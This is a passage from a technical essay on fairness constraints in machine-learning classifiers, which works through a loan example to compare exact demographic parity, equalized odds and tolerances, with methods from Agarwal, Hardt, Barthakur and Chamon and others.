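Refusing someone therefore has a cost of 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would default. Approving them has a cost of $\delta_a$ if they would repay and $1+\delta_a$ if they would default. Weighted by group size, the adjustments sum to zero, so $p_A\delta_A + p_B\delta_B = 0$. For groups of equal size, the adjustments are opposites. With a 90–10 split, an adjustment of 0.1 in the large group goes with −0.9 in the small one.

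### Turning costs into weights and labels

Most training routines accept one label and one weight per example instead of two costs. The conversion uses the lower-cost decision as the label and the difference between the costs as the weight. Suppose the lender adds $\delta = 0.3$ to the cost of approving anyone in group A and subtracts 0.3 in group B.

| Group | Past outcome | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label | Weight |
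|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaid | 1 | 0.3 | Approve | 0.7 |
| A | Defaulted | 0 | 1.3 | Refuse | 1.3 |
| B | Repaid | 1 | −0.3 | Approve | 1.3 |
| B | Defaulted | 0 | 0.7 | Refuse | 0.7 |

For an applicant in A with chance $\eta$ of repaying, approval is better when $0.7\eta > 1.3(1-\eta)$, that is, when $\eta > 0.65$. In B the threshold is 0.35. The general threshold is $(1+\delta_a)/2$, which matches the best thresholds Zeng and colleagues derived. In the example, these thresholds give the best rule for a 10-point tolerance, with selection rates of 40% and 30%.

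If $\delta$ rises above 1, approving a reliable borrower in A has a higher cost than refusing them, so the label changes to "refuse". The method can therefore relabel examples as well as reweight them.

The lender needs group membership to compute the weights, but the trained classifier doesn't have to use it. If it doesn't, the threshold depends on the applicant's probability of belonging to each group, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. With adjustments of 0.3 for group A and −0.3 for the other group, an applicant with a 75% chance of belonging to A faces a threshold of 0.575.

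Other fairness criteria change only the cost adjustments. Equal opportunity applies only to people who would repay, so only their costs are adjusted. In the example, 60 people in A and 29 in B would repay, so an adjustment of 0.3 in A requires one of about −0.62 in B. The thresholds become 0.59 and 0.38. The lender therefore approves the borderline people in both groups, which halves the gap in true positive rates.

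### A game that sets the prices

The lender doesn't know in advance which multipliers $\lambda$ will bring the gap within the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues find them by treating $L(Q,\lambda)$ as the payoff in a two-player game. The learner picks a randomized classifier $Q$ to make $L$ small, while an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make it large, subject to a cap $B$ on the sum of the multipliers. The opponent gains by raising the multiplier on a violated constraint and by lowering the multiplier to zero on a constraint met with room to spare. At equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its choice, and the learner's classifier solves the constrained problem, apart from a small error due to the cap.

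The algorithm keeps a score $\theta_k$ for each constraint, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Set the prices to $\lambda_k = B\,e^{\theta_k} / (1+\sum_{k'} e^{\theta_{k'}})$. The 1 in the denominator leaves part of the cap unspent.
2. Compute the costs and call the solver, which returns the classifier $h_t$ with the lowest total cost at these prices.
3. Form the candidate answer, a lottery that gives every classifier found so far an equal chance, and average the prices used so far.
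4. Stop if neither player could gain more than a chosen amount $\nu$ by departing from these averages.
5. Otherwise, add $s\,[(M\mu(h_t))_k - \hat c_k]$ to each score, where $s$ is a step size, and start again.

Step 5 is called an exponentiated-gradient update because it computes the Lagrange multipliers from exponentials of the scores. The stopping check uses each player's best deviation, and both are simple to compute. The player that sets the multipliers does best by putting the whole cap on the most violated constraint, or by setting every multiplier to zero if the candidate violates none. Finding the learner's best deviation takes one more call to the solver, at the average multipliers.

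The players' average play comes close to an equilibrium, even though their choices in individual rounds may never converge. This is because the learner chooses its best response in every round, and exponentiated gradient guarantees that no fixed set of Lagrange multipliers would have given the other player a much higher total payoff.

### Why exact parity needs a lottery in the example

Suppose the lender runs this procedure with a tolerance of zero. The solver can return only three rules as $\delta$ rises from zero.

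| $\delta$ | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap (A minus B) | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 35 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 43 |
| Above 0.8 | 0% | 100% | −100 points | 131 |

None of them has a gap of zero. Just above 0.8, the threshold in A rises past the 40 people at 0.9 as the threshold in B falls past the 70 people at 0.1, so the lender refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B.

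The updates nevertheless find the answer. Under the middle rule, A's selection rate is 5 points above the overall rate, so each round pushes $\delta$ up a little. Once $\delta$ exceeds 0.8, A's rate is 50 points below the overall rate, and a single round undoes ten of the earlier steps. Over a long run the solver returns the middle rule ten times for every time it returns the extreme one. A lottery with weights 10/11 and 1/11 has a gap of

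$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{11}\times(-100) = 0,$$

and its expected number of errors is $(10\times 43 + 131)/11 = 51$, the lowest possible under exact parity. Both groups have a selection rate of about 36%.

A deterministic rule has to treat identical applicants alike. If the lender can't distinguish between applicants with the same chance of repaying, the best deterministic rule with equal selection rates makes 69 errors. It approves people in A with a 0.6 chance of repaying but refuses those with a 0.9 chance, which would be hard to defend. With a 10-point tolerance, the lender doesn't need a lottery because the middle rule meets the limit.

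### What the average means for an applicant

In the 10/11 lottery, applicants in A with a 90% chance of repaying have a 1-in-11 chance of being refused, and applicants in B with a 10% chance of repaying have a 1-in-11 chance of being approved. The lottery does not affect anyone else. Two people with identical files can receive different decisions, and a strong applicant in A who loses the draw could probably get the loan by applying again.

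The parity guarantee applies to the average over random draws of the classifier. A lender that drew one classifier for the whole pool would have a 10-point gap most of the time, a 100-point gap one time in 11, and never a gap of zero. If it drew separately for each applicant, with 100 applicants per group, the gap would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Fairlearn can draw a different classifier for each person. Its documentation warns that repeated predictions for the same data may differ and describes this as intended. Fixing the random seed makes the output reproducible, but who is rejected then depends on the seed.

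Equally accurate lotteries can also distribute the risk differently. Suppose the extreme rule refused everyone in A but kept B's selection rate at 30%. By drawing this rule a quarter of the time and the middle rule otherwise, the lender would again reach exact parity with 51 expected errors. Strong applicants in A would then face a 1-in-4 chance of refusal instead of 1 in 11, and no weak applicant in B would gain. The method's theorems bound total error and group averages, so they give no reason to prefer either lottery.

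### Deterministic classifiers by grid search

A lender that can't leave decisions to chance can try a grid of values for $\delta$, train one classifier at each, and keep the one with the best combination of error and gap. Agarwal and colleagues offer this as an alternative, though it may lower accuracy or exceed the limit modestly. In the example, a lender with a 5-point tolerance would find no classifier with a gap between 10 points and 100 points in the other direction. A lottery between those two classifiers, with weights 21/22 and 1/22, would meet the tolerance with 47 expected errors. Real scores usually vary more finely, so the gap changes in smaller steps and a single classifier can come closer to the tolerance.

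Grid search also requires many more training runs as the number of groups grows. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six. At ten values per dimension, equalized odds for four groups would take a million training runs.

In *OmniFair*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021) tune the penalty weight more efficiently. They prove that accuracy and the gap each move in only one direction as the weight changes, so a search can keep narrowing the range of weights to bring the gap close to the tolerance. They report that their method runs up to 270 times faster than methods that build constraints into training. For several constraints at once, they adjust the weights by hill climbing. The search still returns one classifier, so it has the same difficulty when the gap jumps past the tolerance.

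### What the theorems guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues first bound the number of rounds. Let $|K|$ be the number of constraints and $\rho$ the largest amount by which any classifier can break one. After $t$ rounds, the most that either player could gain by changing is at most

$$\frac{B\ln(|K|+1)}{s\,t} + s\rho^2 B.$$

A step size of $s=\nu/(2\rho^2B)$ makes the second term $\nu/2$, and the first term falls to $\nu/2$ after

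$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\ln(|K|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. The number of constraints matters little, because it enters through a logarithm, but halving $\nu$ or doubling $B$ multiplies the bound by four.

A further theorem covers the quality of the result. Let $Q^*$ be the most accurate randomized classifier that satisfies the true constraints, and let $\gamma_k$ be the left-hand side of constraint $k$, such as group A's deviation from the overall selection rate. With high probability over the training sample, the returned classifier $\hat Q$ satisfies

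$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) \le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu + \tilde O(n^{-\alpha}),$$

$$\gamma_k(\hat Q) \le c_k + \frac{1+2\nu}{B} + \sum_j |M_{k,j}|\,\tilde O(n_j^{-\alpha}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $n_j$ is the number used to compute the $j$th average, for example the size of group A. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on the family of classifiers and is usually 1/2. $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The sampling term in the second line is larger for smaller groups.

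The other terms come from a short argument. Suppose that $\hat Q$ exceeds its most violated training limit by $v$. The price-setter could put the whole cap on that constraint and collect $Bv$ on top of the error, and since it can't gain more than $\nu$ by doing so, the current payment is at least $\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) + Bv - \nu$. The learner could switch to any $Q$ that meets the limits, which would cost it at most $\mathrm{err}(Q)$, so the current payment is at most $\mathrm{err}(Q)+\nu$. Combining the two gives

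$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) + Bv \le \mathrm{err}(Q) + 2\nu.$$

Since $Bv$ can't be negative, the error is at most $2\nu$ above the best. Since two error rates can't differ by more than 1, $v$ is at most $(1+2\nu)/B$.

The 1 in the general formula is very conservative. In the loan example, exact parity raises the error rate by 8 percentage points, so 0.08 could replace it. With $B=100$ and $\nu=0.01$, this would reduce the allowed excess from about one percentage point to a tenth of a point.

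The bound on the number of rounds is even more conservative. For demographic parity with two groups and these values of $B$ and $\nu$, the general version gives about 2.6 billion rounds, whereas Fairlearn stops after 50 by default. The bound guarantees that the procedure ends, but a user learns more from the stopping check, which measures how close a particular run came to equilibrium.

These results assume that the solver finds the classifier with the lowest total cost in the whole family, which common solvers don't guarantee. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimize a smoother formula instead of the weighted count of mistakes. If the solver misses a classifier with a lower total cost, the stopping check underestimates what the learner could gain, and the run may end with more error than the theorem allows. The lender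 can still measure the gap on the training data directly, so a weak solver is more likely to cause an unnoticed loss of accuracy than an unnoticed breach of the tolerance on that data.

### Fairlearn

Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, which is now a general toolkit. Version 0.14.0 is dated June 2026 on piwheels' *fairlearn* page. The user supplies a constraint and a training routine that accepts example weights. After each round, Fairlearn can also compute the best probabilities for a lottery over all the classifiers found so far, whereas the published algorithm gives them equal chances. In the loan example, this added step would find the 10/11 mixture as soon as both rules had appeared.

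Fairlearn's `eps` argument is easy to misread. It originally set both the tolerance and the cap on the multipliers, but the developers later separated the two, according to a change log on GitHub. The tolerance is now set by the constraint's `difference_bound`, and since version 0.5.0 `eps` has controlled only the cap. The documentation still introduces `eps` as the "allowed fairness constraint violation", so someone who sets it to 0.05 may believe they have chosen a 5-point tolerance when the limit is still the default. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the documentation of several fairness toolkits and found it uneven. For Fairlearn's reductions, they found the fairness guarantee only in the technical reference.

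Fairlearn can also limit ratios. According to its *Mitigation* guide, a bound $r$ requires each group's rate to lie between $r$ and $1/r$ times the overall rate. Multiplying by the overall rate makes these conditions linear, so the same algorithm can handle them. The lowest rate is then at least $r^2$ times the highest. Setting $r = 0.9$ guarantees a ratio of at least 0.81, which is slightly stricter than the four-fifths rule. For example, selection rates of 40% and 32% in two groups of equal size satisfy the rule but violate the bound, because 32% is only 0.89 times the overall rate of 36%.

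The guide also describes control features, which apply the constraint separately within bands such as income levels. It urges caution, because past discrimination may be why income differs by race. The newer guide, Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, warns more generally that driving a metric close to zero "does not mean that the results are fair".

### Criteria that condition on the decision

Calibration doesn't fit the linear form because it conditions on the classifier's own output. The same is true of predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to default equally often in every group.

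Choosing at random between two classifiers averages their selection rates, weighted by the probability of choosing each, but generally doesn't average rates among the people selected. Suppose one classifier approves 10 people, none of whom default, and another approves 90, half of whom default. Choosing each with probability 1/2 gives 50 expected approvals and 22.5 expected defaults. That is a default rate of 45%, while the average of the two classifiers' default rates is 25%.

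Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, handle predictive parity by fixing a range for the rate in advance. If at most 15% of approved applicants in each group may default, then

$$\text{expected defaults} - 0.15 \times \text{expected approvals} \le 0,$$

which is linear. In the loan example, the unconstrained lender approves 70 people in A, of whom it expects 16 to default, a rate of 23%. Under the 15% limit, each approval at 0.9 leaves 0.05 to spare and each approval at 0.6 uses 0.25. The 40 strong applicants therefore leave room for 8 of the 30 borderline ones. The lender expects 7.2 defaults among 48 approvals, which is exactly 15%.

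To compare groups with each other, Celis and colleagues solve the problem for a series of ranges and keep the most accurate solution. Requiring the lowest rate to be at least 0.8 of the highest takes at most 80 ranges if the lender accepts an extra slack of 0.01. The number of ranges grows quickly when the lender combines several criteria. Once a range is fixed, its constraints also fit the form that Agarwal and colleagues use, so their algorithm could in principle solve the problem for each range. The obstacle is comparing the groups' rates directly, without a range.

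Celis and colleagues estimate the joint distribution of features, groups and labels and compute thresholds from it, instead of retraining a classifier for each penalty on constraint violations. Their guarantee therefore weakens as the estimate gets worse. Zhang and colleagues' method also handles predictive parity, using example weights that depend on the current model.

### Numerical predictions and several classes

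Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extend the reduction to numerical predictions by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prediction is at least 0.1 or at least 0.2. Their version of demographic parity limits, at every threshold $z$, how far the share of a group with predictions of at least $z$ may deviate from the overall share. Any decision made by applying a single cutoff to the predictions then stays within the same tolerance. Unlike the Wasserstein distances that Wang and colleagues use, this measure doesn't account for how far apart the predictions are. If everyone in one group had a predicted income just below a threshold and everyone in the other just above it, the measured gap would be as large as if the predicted incomes were \$10,000 apart.

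If predictions range from 0 to 1 and the $N$ thresholds are evenly spaced, rounding adds at most $1/N$ to the loss. Each training example becomes $N$ examples, one per threshold, and the cost-sensitive solver handles them together. With 40 thresholds, a training set of 24,000 people becomes almost a million examples. For larger data sets, Agarwal and colleagues instead assign each person a target value and fit the targets by least squares. This shortcut is faster but has no guarantee. On one data set, their method did slightly worse than the original reduction for classification, and they attribute the difference to the shortcut.

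The same work covers bounded group loss, which requires the average loss in each group to stay below a fixed level. This criterion doesn't compare groups, so the learner never has to worsen its predictions for one group to match another. If the required level is unattainable, the algorithm reports that no solution exists. The researchers take this as a sign that the lender needs more data or better features for the group whose loss stays too high.

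Fairlearn's reductions apply to binary classification and regression. For decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approving, refusing or referring to an officer, *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) gives a method that adjusts the outputs of an existing model without retraining it. The method covers demographic parity and equalized odds, with a separate tolerance for each group, and can also limit how many decisions differ from those of an older classifier.

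Their randomized classifier chooses outcome $y$ for a person with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,[\text{expected loss of } y + \text{priced constraint costs of } y]\big).$$

A large $\beta$ makes the choice almost deterministic, and a smaller one randomizes the decision for more people. With the loan example's $\delta$ of 0.3 and $\beta = 20$, an applicant in A with a 60% chance of repaying gets approved about 12% of the time instead of never. At the optimal Lagrange multipliers, this smoothing adds at most $\ln(m)/\beta$ to the expected loss, where $m$ is the number of possible outcomes. It also makes the multipliers easier to compute. Once the lender has estimated the probabilities that enter the costs, it can find the multipliers using only unlabeled examples.

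Chzhen and colleagues call the main optimality theorem of Celis and colleagues "slightly problematic". The loan example shows one way it can fail. If the limits require selection rates between 35% and 37% in both groups, the 10/11 lottery satisfies them but no deterministic rule does, even though the theorem guarantees a deterministic threshold rule for any set of limits.

The newer theory requires that some classifier satisfy every constraint by a positive margin. A rule that gives everyone the same outcome does this at any positive tolerance, because its gap is zero. No classifier can do it at zero tolerance, because a gap can't be less than zero. The proofs therefore cover arbitrarily small positive tolerances but not exact parity.

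## The case for exact parity

Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity are all defined as equalities, so any tolerance above zero needs a separate justification. Suppose a lender adopts demographic parity because it thinks race should make no difference to a person's chance of a loan. That reason rules out a 5-point gap in approval rates as firmly as a 20-point one. The lender might accept 5 points for another reason, such as fewer errors, but it would then have to explain why it chose 5 rather than 2 or 10. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, argue that enforcing equality directly avoids the difficulty of choosing a tolerance.

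People who favor a tolerance can answer that a tolerance of zero also needs a justification. In the example with 200 applicants, exact demographic parity adds 8 expected errors compared with a 10-point tolerance, and each error is either a refused borrower who would have repaid or a loan that ends in default.

### An accurate classifier uses the whole tolerance

A learner that minimizes error will use all of the tolerance it is given, and always against the same group, so the disparity that remains is systematic rather than accidental.

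Let $h^*$ be the most accurate unconstrained classifier, with a gap $G > \varepsilon$ in favor of group A. Suppose that no classifier within the limit is as accurate as $h^*$, and take any permitted classifier $Q$ whose gap $g$ is below $\varepsilon$. The value of $g$ can be zero, or negative if $Q$ favors group B. Now use $h^*$ with probability

$$\theta = \frac{\varepsilon - g}{G - g}$$

and $Q$ otherwise. This lottery has a gap of $\theta G + (1-\theta)g = \varepsilon$, so the constraint permits it, and it makes fewer errors than $Q$ because $h^*$ does. So $Q$ can't be the best permitted classifier. The best one has a gap of exactly $\varepsilon$, in favor of A.

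The proof requires a single linear gap and a lender that is allowed to randomize. Without randomization, the gap moves in steps, so it can stop short of the limit. For equalized odds, which has two gaps, the same reasoning shows only that at least one of them reaches the limit in its original direction.

A lender that uses all of a 5-point tolerance approves 50,000 fewer of a million group B applicants than it would at group A's rate. Chance differences would tend to cancel out across lenders because they would favor each group about half the time, but the gaps left by a tolerance don't cancel if every lender's unconstrained gap favors the same group.

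Allowing a gap only in group B's favor doesn't improve accuracy over exact parity. By the same lottery argument, any advantage for B would add errors, so the most accurate classifier under that rule has a gap of zero. A tolerance therefore improves accuracy only by allowing a gap against the group with the lower rate.

However, closing the remaining gap doesn't necessarily help that group. At a 10-point tolerance, the lender in the example approves 40% of A and 30% of B. One of the two equally accurate ways to reach exact parity is to refuse 10 strong applicants in A, which leaves B at 30%.

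### Reaching equality by adjusting thresholds

A lender can reach exact parity without retraining its model. Hardt and colleagues start from an existing score $R$ and choose how to turn it into decisions in each group. Group $a$'s ROC curve consists of the points

$$C_a(t) = \big(P(R>t \mid A=a, Y=0),\; P(R>t \mid A=a, Y=1)\big)$$

which give its false positive and true positive rates at each threshold $t$. Randomizing between thresholds puts a group anywhere on the straight line between their points. Each group can therefore reach its whole convex hull, which is the region between the curve and the diagonal with any dents in the curve filled in. For equalized odds, the lender picks the point with the lowest expected loss among those that lie in every group's region. For equal opportunity, one fixed threshold per group is enough if the score varies continuously.

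The table applies this to the 200 applicants. Each pair gives the false positive rate and then the true positive rate.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 40%, 90% | 3%, 62% | 35 |
| Exact equal opportunity | 26%, 76% | 11%, 76% | 39.8 |
| Exact equalized odds, fewest errors | 10%, 60% | 10%, 60% | 46.7 |
| Exact equalized odds, where the curves cross | 31%, 81% | 31%, 81% | 51.4 |

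The third row is a problem for defenders of exact parity. Group B's curve passes above that point, so the lender has to make less accurate decisions about B than its score allows. It approves strong applicants in B only 92% of the time and approves everyone else in B at random about 8% of the time. The share of creditworthy people in B who get a loan falls from 62% to 60%. A lender that wanted equalized odds to benefit B could choose the point in the last row, but it would make 4.7 more errors.

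Hardt and colleagues defend this loss of performance as an incentive. Since the group with the worst predictions sets the limit for everyone, poor predictions hurt the decision maker, who gains by finding better features for that group. A tolerance weakens the incentive because it lets the decision maker leave that group slightly behind. But the incentive works only if better data exist, and until the decision maker finds them, the loss of performance also hurts applicants.

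They also bound the loss from starting with an imperfect score. Suppose that, among people with the same group and true label, the share above any threshold differs by at most $d$ between the actual score and the ideal score. The adjusted classifier's expected loss is then at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ above that of the best classifier with equalized odds. If $d$ is 0.01, the extra loss is less than 0.03 on a scale where a wrong decision has a loss of 1.

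Hardt and colleagues also give a result that weakens the claim that every gap must be justified. They construct a case with two scores. The first combines a relevant record with a marker of group membership, such as the languages a person speaks at home. The second uses only wealth, which predicts repayment and differs between groups. Both scores have the same joint distribution with group and outcome, so no test based only on score, group and outcome can tell them apart. Both violate equalized odds, but correcting the violation removes the group marker from the first score and adds an adjustment for group membership to the second.

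Exact parity is also possible when decisions arrive one at a time and the learner sees only the result of the action it took. *Statistical Parity with Exponential Weights* gives a method that ensures exact demographic parity on every trial. Its performance guarantee compares the method only with others that also satisfy parity, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring parity.

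### Training under an equality constraint

Much of the theory of constrained training covers only inequalities. A real model, such as a neural network, can usually only approximate the ideal classifier, so its rate for each group is slightly different. For an inequality, the proof can start from an ideal classifier that meets a slightly stricter limit, so that the approximation still meets the original one. An equality has no stricter version, and a model that approximates a classifier with a zero gap will have a gap near zero but almost never exactly zero.

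Barthakur and Chamon prove a result for equalities under stronger assumptions. Let $P^\star$ be the lowest true loss that the model family can achieve under the constraints, and let $\hat D^\star$ be the value of the training problem after Lagrange multipliers replace the constraints. With high probability,

$$|P^\star - \hat D^\star| \le (1+\Gamma_0)\,L\omega + L L_\theta R(\omega) + (1+\Gamma)\,\zeta(N).$$

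Here $\omega$ is the distance between the ideal classifier and the nearest model in the family, and $\zeta(N)$ is the sampling error with $N$ examples. $\Gamma_0$ and $\Gamma$ are total sizes of Lagrange multipliers, so the bound is looser when meeting the constraints raises the loss more. $L$ measures how fast the loss and constraint formulas change with the model's output, and $L_\theta$ measures how fast the output changes with the model's parameters. The middle term is added for equality constraints, and $R(\omega)$ is how far the parameters may have to move to bring a nearly zero gap to exactly zero. A richer model family makes $\omega$ smaller but usually makes $\zeta(N)$ larger.

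The assumptions are partly technical, and fairness problems don't always meet them:

- The model family must be able to produce every combination of small positive and negative constraint values, in the population and in the training sample. Demographic parity breaks this condition if every group has its own constraint, because deviations from the overall rate, weighted by group size, always sum to zero. Dropping one constraint, which the others imply, removes the problem.
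- No single combination of features and label may have positive probability. The loan example violates this because many applicants are identical, which is why exact parity needed a lottery there. Data made up entirely of categories violate it too.
- The loss and constraint formulas must change gradually with the model's output. A yes-or-no decision jumps at the threshold, so the theorem applies to a smooth substitute for the selection rate.
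- Training averages must approach the true averages for all models in the family at once, a standard requirement in learning theory.

The bound also applies to the best achievable loss, not to the gap of the model that training returns. The algorithm alternates between improving the model and adjusting each multiplier in proportion to the measured gap. A multiplier on an equality constraint can be positive or negative, so it can push a group's rate up or down. Barthakur and Chamon prove that the average value of the Lagrangian over the run approaches $\hat D^\star$, but they acknowledge that recovering a good model that meets the constraints can be difficult. Single gradient steps were enough in their experiments. Whatever model training returns, no finite sample could certify that its gap is exactly zero for new people.

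### Very small tolerances

If equality is hard to analyze, a lender might use a tiny tolerance instead. Barthakur and Chamon warn that this can make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that the multipliers become so large that the problem is hard to solve numerically. Their example looks for the smallest solution to a system of linear equations. The simplest case is to minimize $\tfrac12 w^2$ subject to $w=1$, where the multiplier has size 1. Replacing the equality with $\tfrac12(w-1)^2 \le \varepsilon$ changes the multiplier to

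$$\lambda = \frac{1-\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}.$$

It is 9 at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and 99 at $\varepsilon = 0.00005$, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

But this growth comes from squaring the gap. With the ordinary two-sided tolerance $|w-1| \le \varepsilon$, the solution is $w = 1-\varepsilon$ and the multiplier is also $1-\varepsilon$, which stays close to 1 for small $\varepsilon$. Barthakur and Chamon's own analysis of two-sided limits supports this, since at $\varepsilon=0$ the difference between the upper and lower multipliers acts exactly as the single multiplier on the equality. The example is a good reason not to limit a squared gap, but a weak argument against a small tolerance of the usual kind.

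Barthakur and Chamon compared the two approaches on the COMPAS data, records of US criminal defendants published by ProPublica. They trained logistic regression models to predict which of the 6,172 people left after data cleaning would reoffend within two years. They used ten random splits of the data, with 70% for training, and required each racial group's rate of positive predictions to match the overall rate. During training, they replaced the yes-or-no decision with a smooth S-shaped function of the score.

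The equality constraint gave the lowest disparity between groups. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave comparable disparity and multipliers indistinguishable from those under the equality constraint. At a tolerance of 0.01, both differed noticeably.

A tolerance of 0.0001 is effectively zero here. The training sets had about 4,320 people, so even if they had all belonged to one group, changing a single decision would have moved that group's rate by more than 0.0002. The looser setting, 0.01, is Fairlearn's default, so the experiment suggests that an ordinary tolerance leaves a visible gap. A tolerance permits such a gap by definition, and Barthakur and Chamon draw no conclusion about how much accuracy the tolerance saves. Their features were also all categorical, including age bands and ranges of prior offenses, so the data don't meet the theorem's second condition.

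A more distinctive use of equality constraints is to set the rate itself. Requiring a rate of 50% in every racial group gave the same test accuracy as ordinary demographic parity, with similar disparity, but requiring 10% or 90% produced nearly constant classifiers. In the loan example, exact parity makes the same number of errors at 30% as at 40%, so prescribing a rate would determine which one the lender uses.

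### When exact equal opportunity makes prediction useless

For some populations, no classifier with exact equal opportunity is more accurate than one that gives everyone the same prediction. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that we can restate in terms of 800 loan applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Most accurate decision |
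|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 45% | Refuse |
| 1 | 100 | 75% | Approve |
| 2 | 200 | 75% | Approve |
| 2 | 200 | 80% | Approve |

Approving everyone is right 65% of the time. The most accurate rule refuses the 300 people with a 45% chance of repaying and is right 68.75% of the time, which is 30 more correct decisions. But it refuses 135 of the 210 people in group 1 who would repay, and nobody in group 2. To equalize the true positive rates, the lender would also have to refuse about 199 people in group 2 who would repay. Even if it refused the weaker applicants first, it would lose about 137 correct decisions, more than the 30 it gained. Refusing only some of the 300 would also lose more correct decisions in group 2 than it gained in group 1, so the most accurate rule with exact equal opportunity is to approve everyone.

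Any positive tolerance allows a small improvement in accuracy. With a 5-point tolerance, the lender can raise accuracy from 65% to about 65.3% by refusing about 23 of the 300 people, all of them in group 1.

Pinzón and colleagues prove that such distributions exist for any set of possible features with at least two values. Their construction needs uncertain labels, since a perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity. The most accurate rule must approve everyone in one group and refuse only part of the other. Writing $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the population shares of the refused and approved parts of the second group, $P_3$ for the share of the first group, and $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ for their chances of repaying, the conditions include

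$$Q_1 + Q_3 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_1Q_1 + P_2Q_2 < P_3Q_1.$$

Since $Q_2 > Q_1$, the second inequality implies that $P_3$ is more than half of the population. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the example above, with equal groups, does not satisfy them.

Something similar could happen when most people have the same label and the features predict poorly, because a constant classifier is hard to beat in that case. It doesn't happen in the other lending cases. With the 200 applicants, exact equal opportunity is about 80% accurate, compared with 55.5% for refusing everyone. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, it kept 92.8% of the profit. The theorem shows that a lender should compare its constrained classifier with a constant one, but it doesn't estimate how often the constrained classifier will do no better.

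### The conflict with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of training. In its strict form, changing one record can change the probability that training produces any given classifier by at most a fixed factor. In 2019, Cummings and colleagues proved that no classifier can satisfy both strict differential privacy and exact equal opportunity and still be more accurate than a constant rule, a result summarized in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021). *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) describes a similar impossibility theorem that also covers demographic parity and equalized odds.

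The conflict arises because multiplying a positive probability by a fixed factor can't make it zero. Changing records one at a time can turn any data set into any other of the same size, so a classifier that training might return on one data set is possible on all of them. The lender can therefore guarantee a zero gap only if every possible classifier has a zero gap on every data set, which is true only of rules that ignore the applicant.

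This result gives little support for a tolerance. Pinzón and colleagues note an apparent error in the 2019 proof but accept the theorem. They credit Agarwal (2020), who is not the lead author of the reductions method, with extending it to any distribution and to gaps that are bounded instead of zero. A lender that needs strict privacy and a guaranteed limit on the gap therefore has the same problem at 5 points as at zero.

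Weaker guarantees avoid the conflict. Some private algorithms for equalized odds use a looser definition of privacy, which lets the probabilities differ by a small amount more than the fixed factor allows. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) gives algorithms for both the strict and the looser definition. These algorithms meet fairness constraints to within a chosen tolerance, using solvers that may fail with a small probability, and mainly protect the protected attribute rather than the whole record. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to a lender that trains without differential privacy.

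## The case against parity constraints, exact or relaxed

A parity constraint usually makes a lender apply different standards to different groups, and some people think this is unfair whatever its effect on the gap between groups. Relaxing the constraint doesn't meet their objection, because the standards still differ.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, make this argument about courts that decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Suppose preventing a violent crime adds 1 to the total benefit and detaining anyone subtracts $c$. If a defendant would commit a violent crime with probability $\eta$, the expected benefit of detention is $\eta - c$. The rule with the greatest total benefit therefore detains everyone whose risk is at least $c$, whatever their race.

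Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group. A court might detain white defendants whose risk is at least 10% but Black defendants only if theirs is at least 20%. It would then release some Black defendants while detaining white defendants who are no more dangerous. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say a single threshold satisfies an important idea of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard. They add that US courts would probably apply strict scrutiny to race-specific thresholds.

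Threshold rules are still the best ones when false positive rates may differ by a fixed amount, and a limit that binds still pulls the thresholds apart. For demographic parity with two groups, the formula from the case for a tolerance puts the lender's thresholds

$$\frac{t}{2p_a p_b}$$

apart, where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the groups' shares of all applicants and $t$ is the Lagrange multiplier. A looser tolerance makes $t$ smaller, but $t$ reaches zero only when the constraint has no effect.

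Suppose two groups are the same size, and applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 20% to 100% in group A and from 0% to 80% in group B. A lender that uses a single threshold of 50% approves 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B.

| Tolerance | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 10 points | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| 5 points | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
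| 0 (exact parity) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

At a 10-point tolerance, the lender refuses someone in A with a 55% chance of repaying and approves someone in B with a 45% chance. Anyone who objects in principle to a 20-point difference in thresholds will also object to a 12-point difference. The lender could meet the 10-point tolerance with one threshold for everyone, but only by setting it at 8% or lower, which would approve almost everyone, or at 92% or higher, which would refuse almost everyone.

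### What parity cost in Broward County

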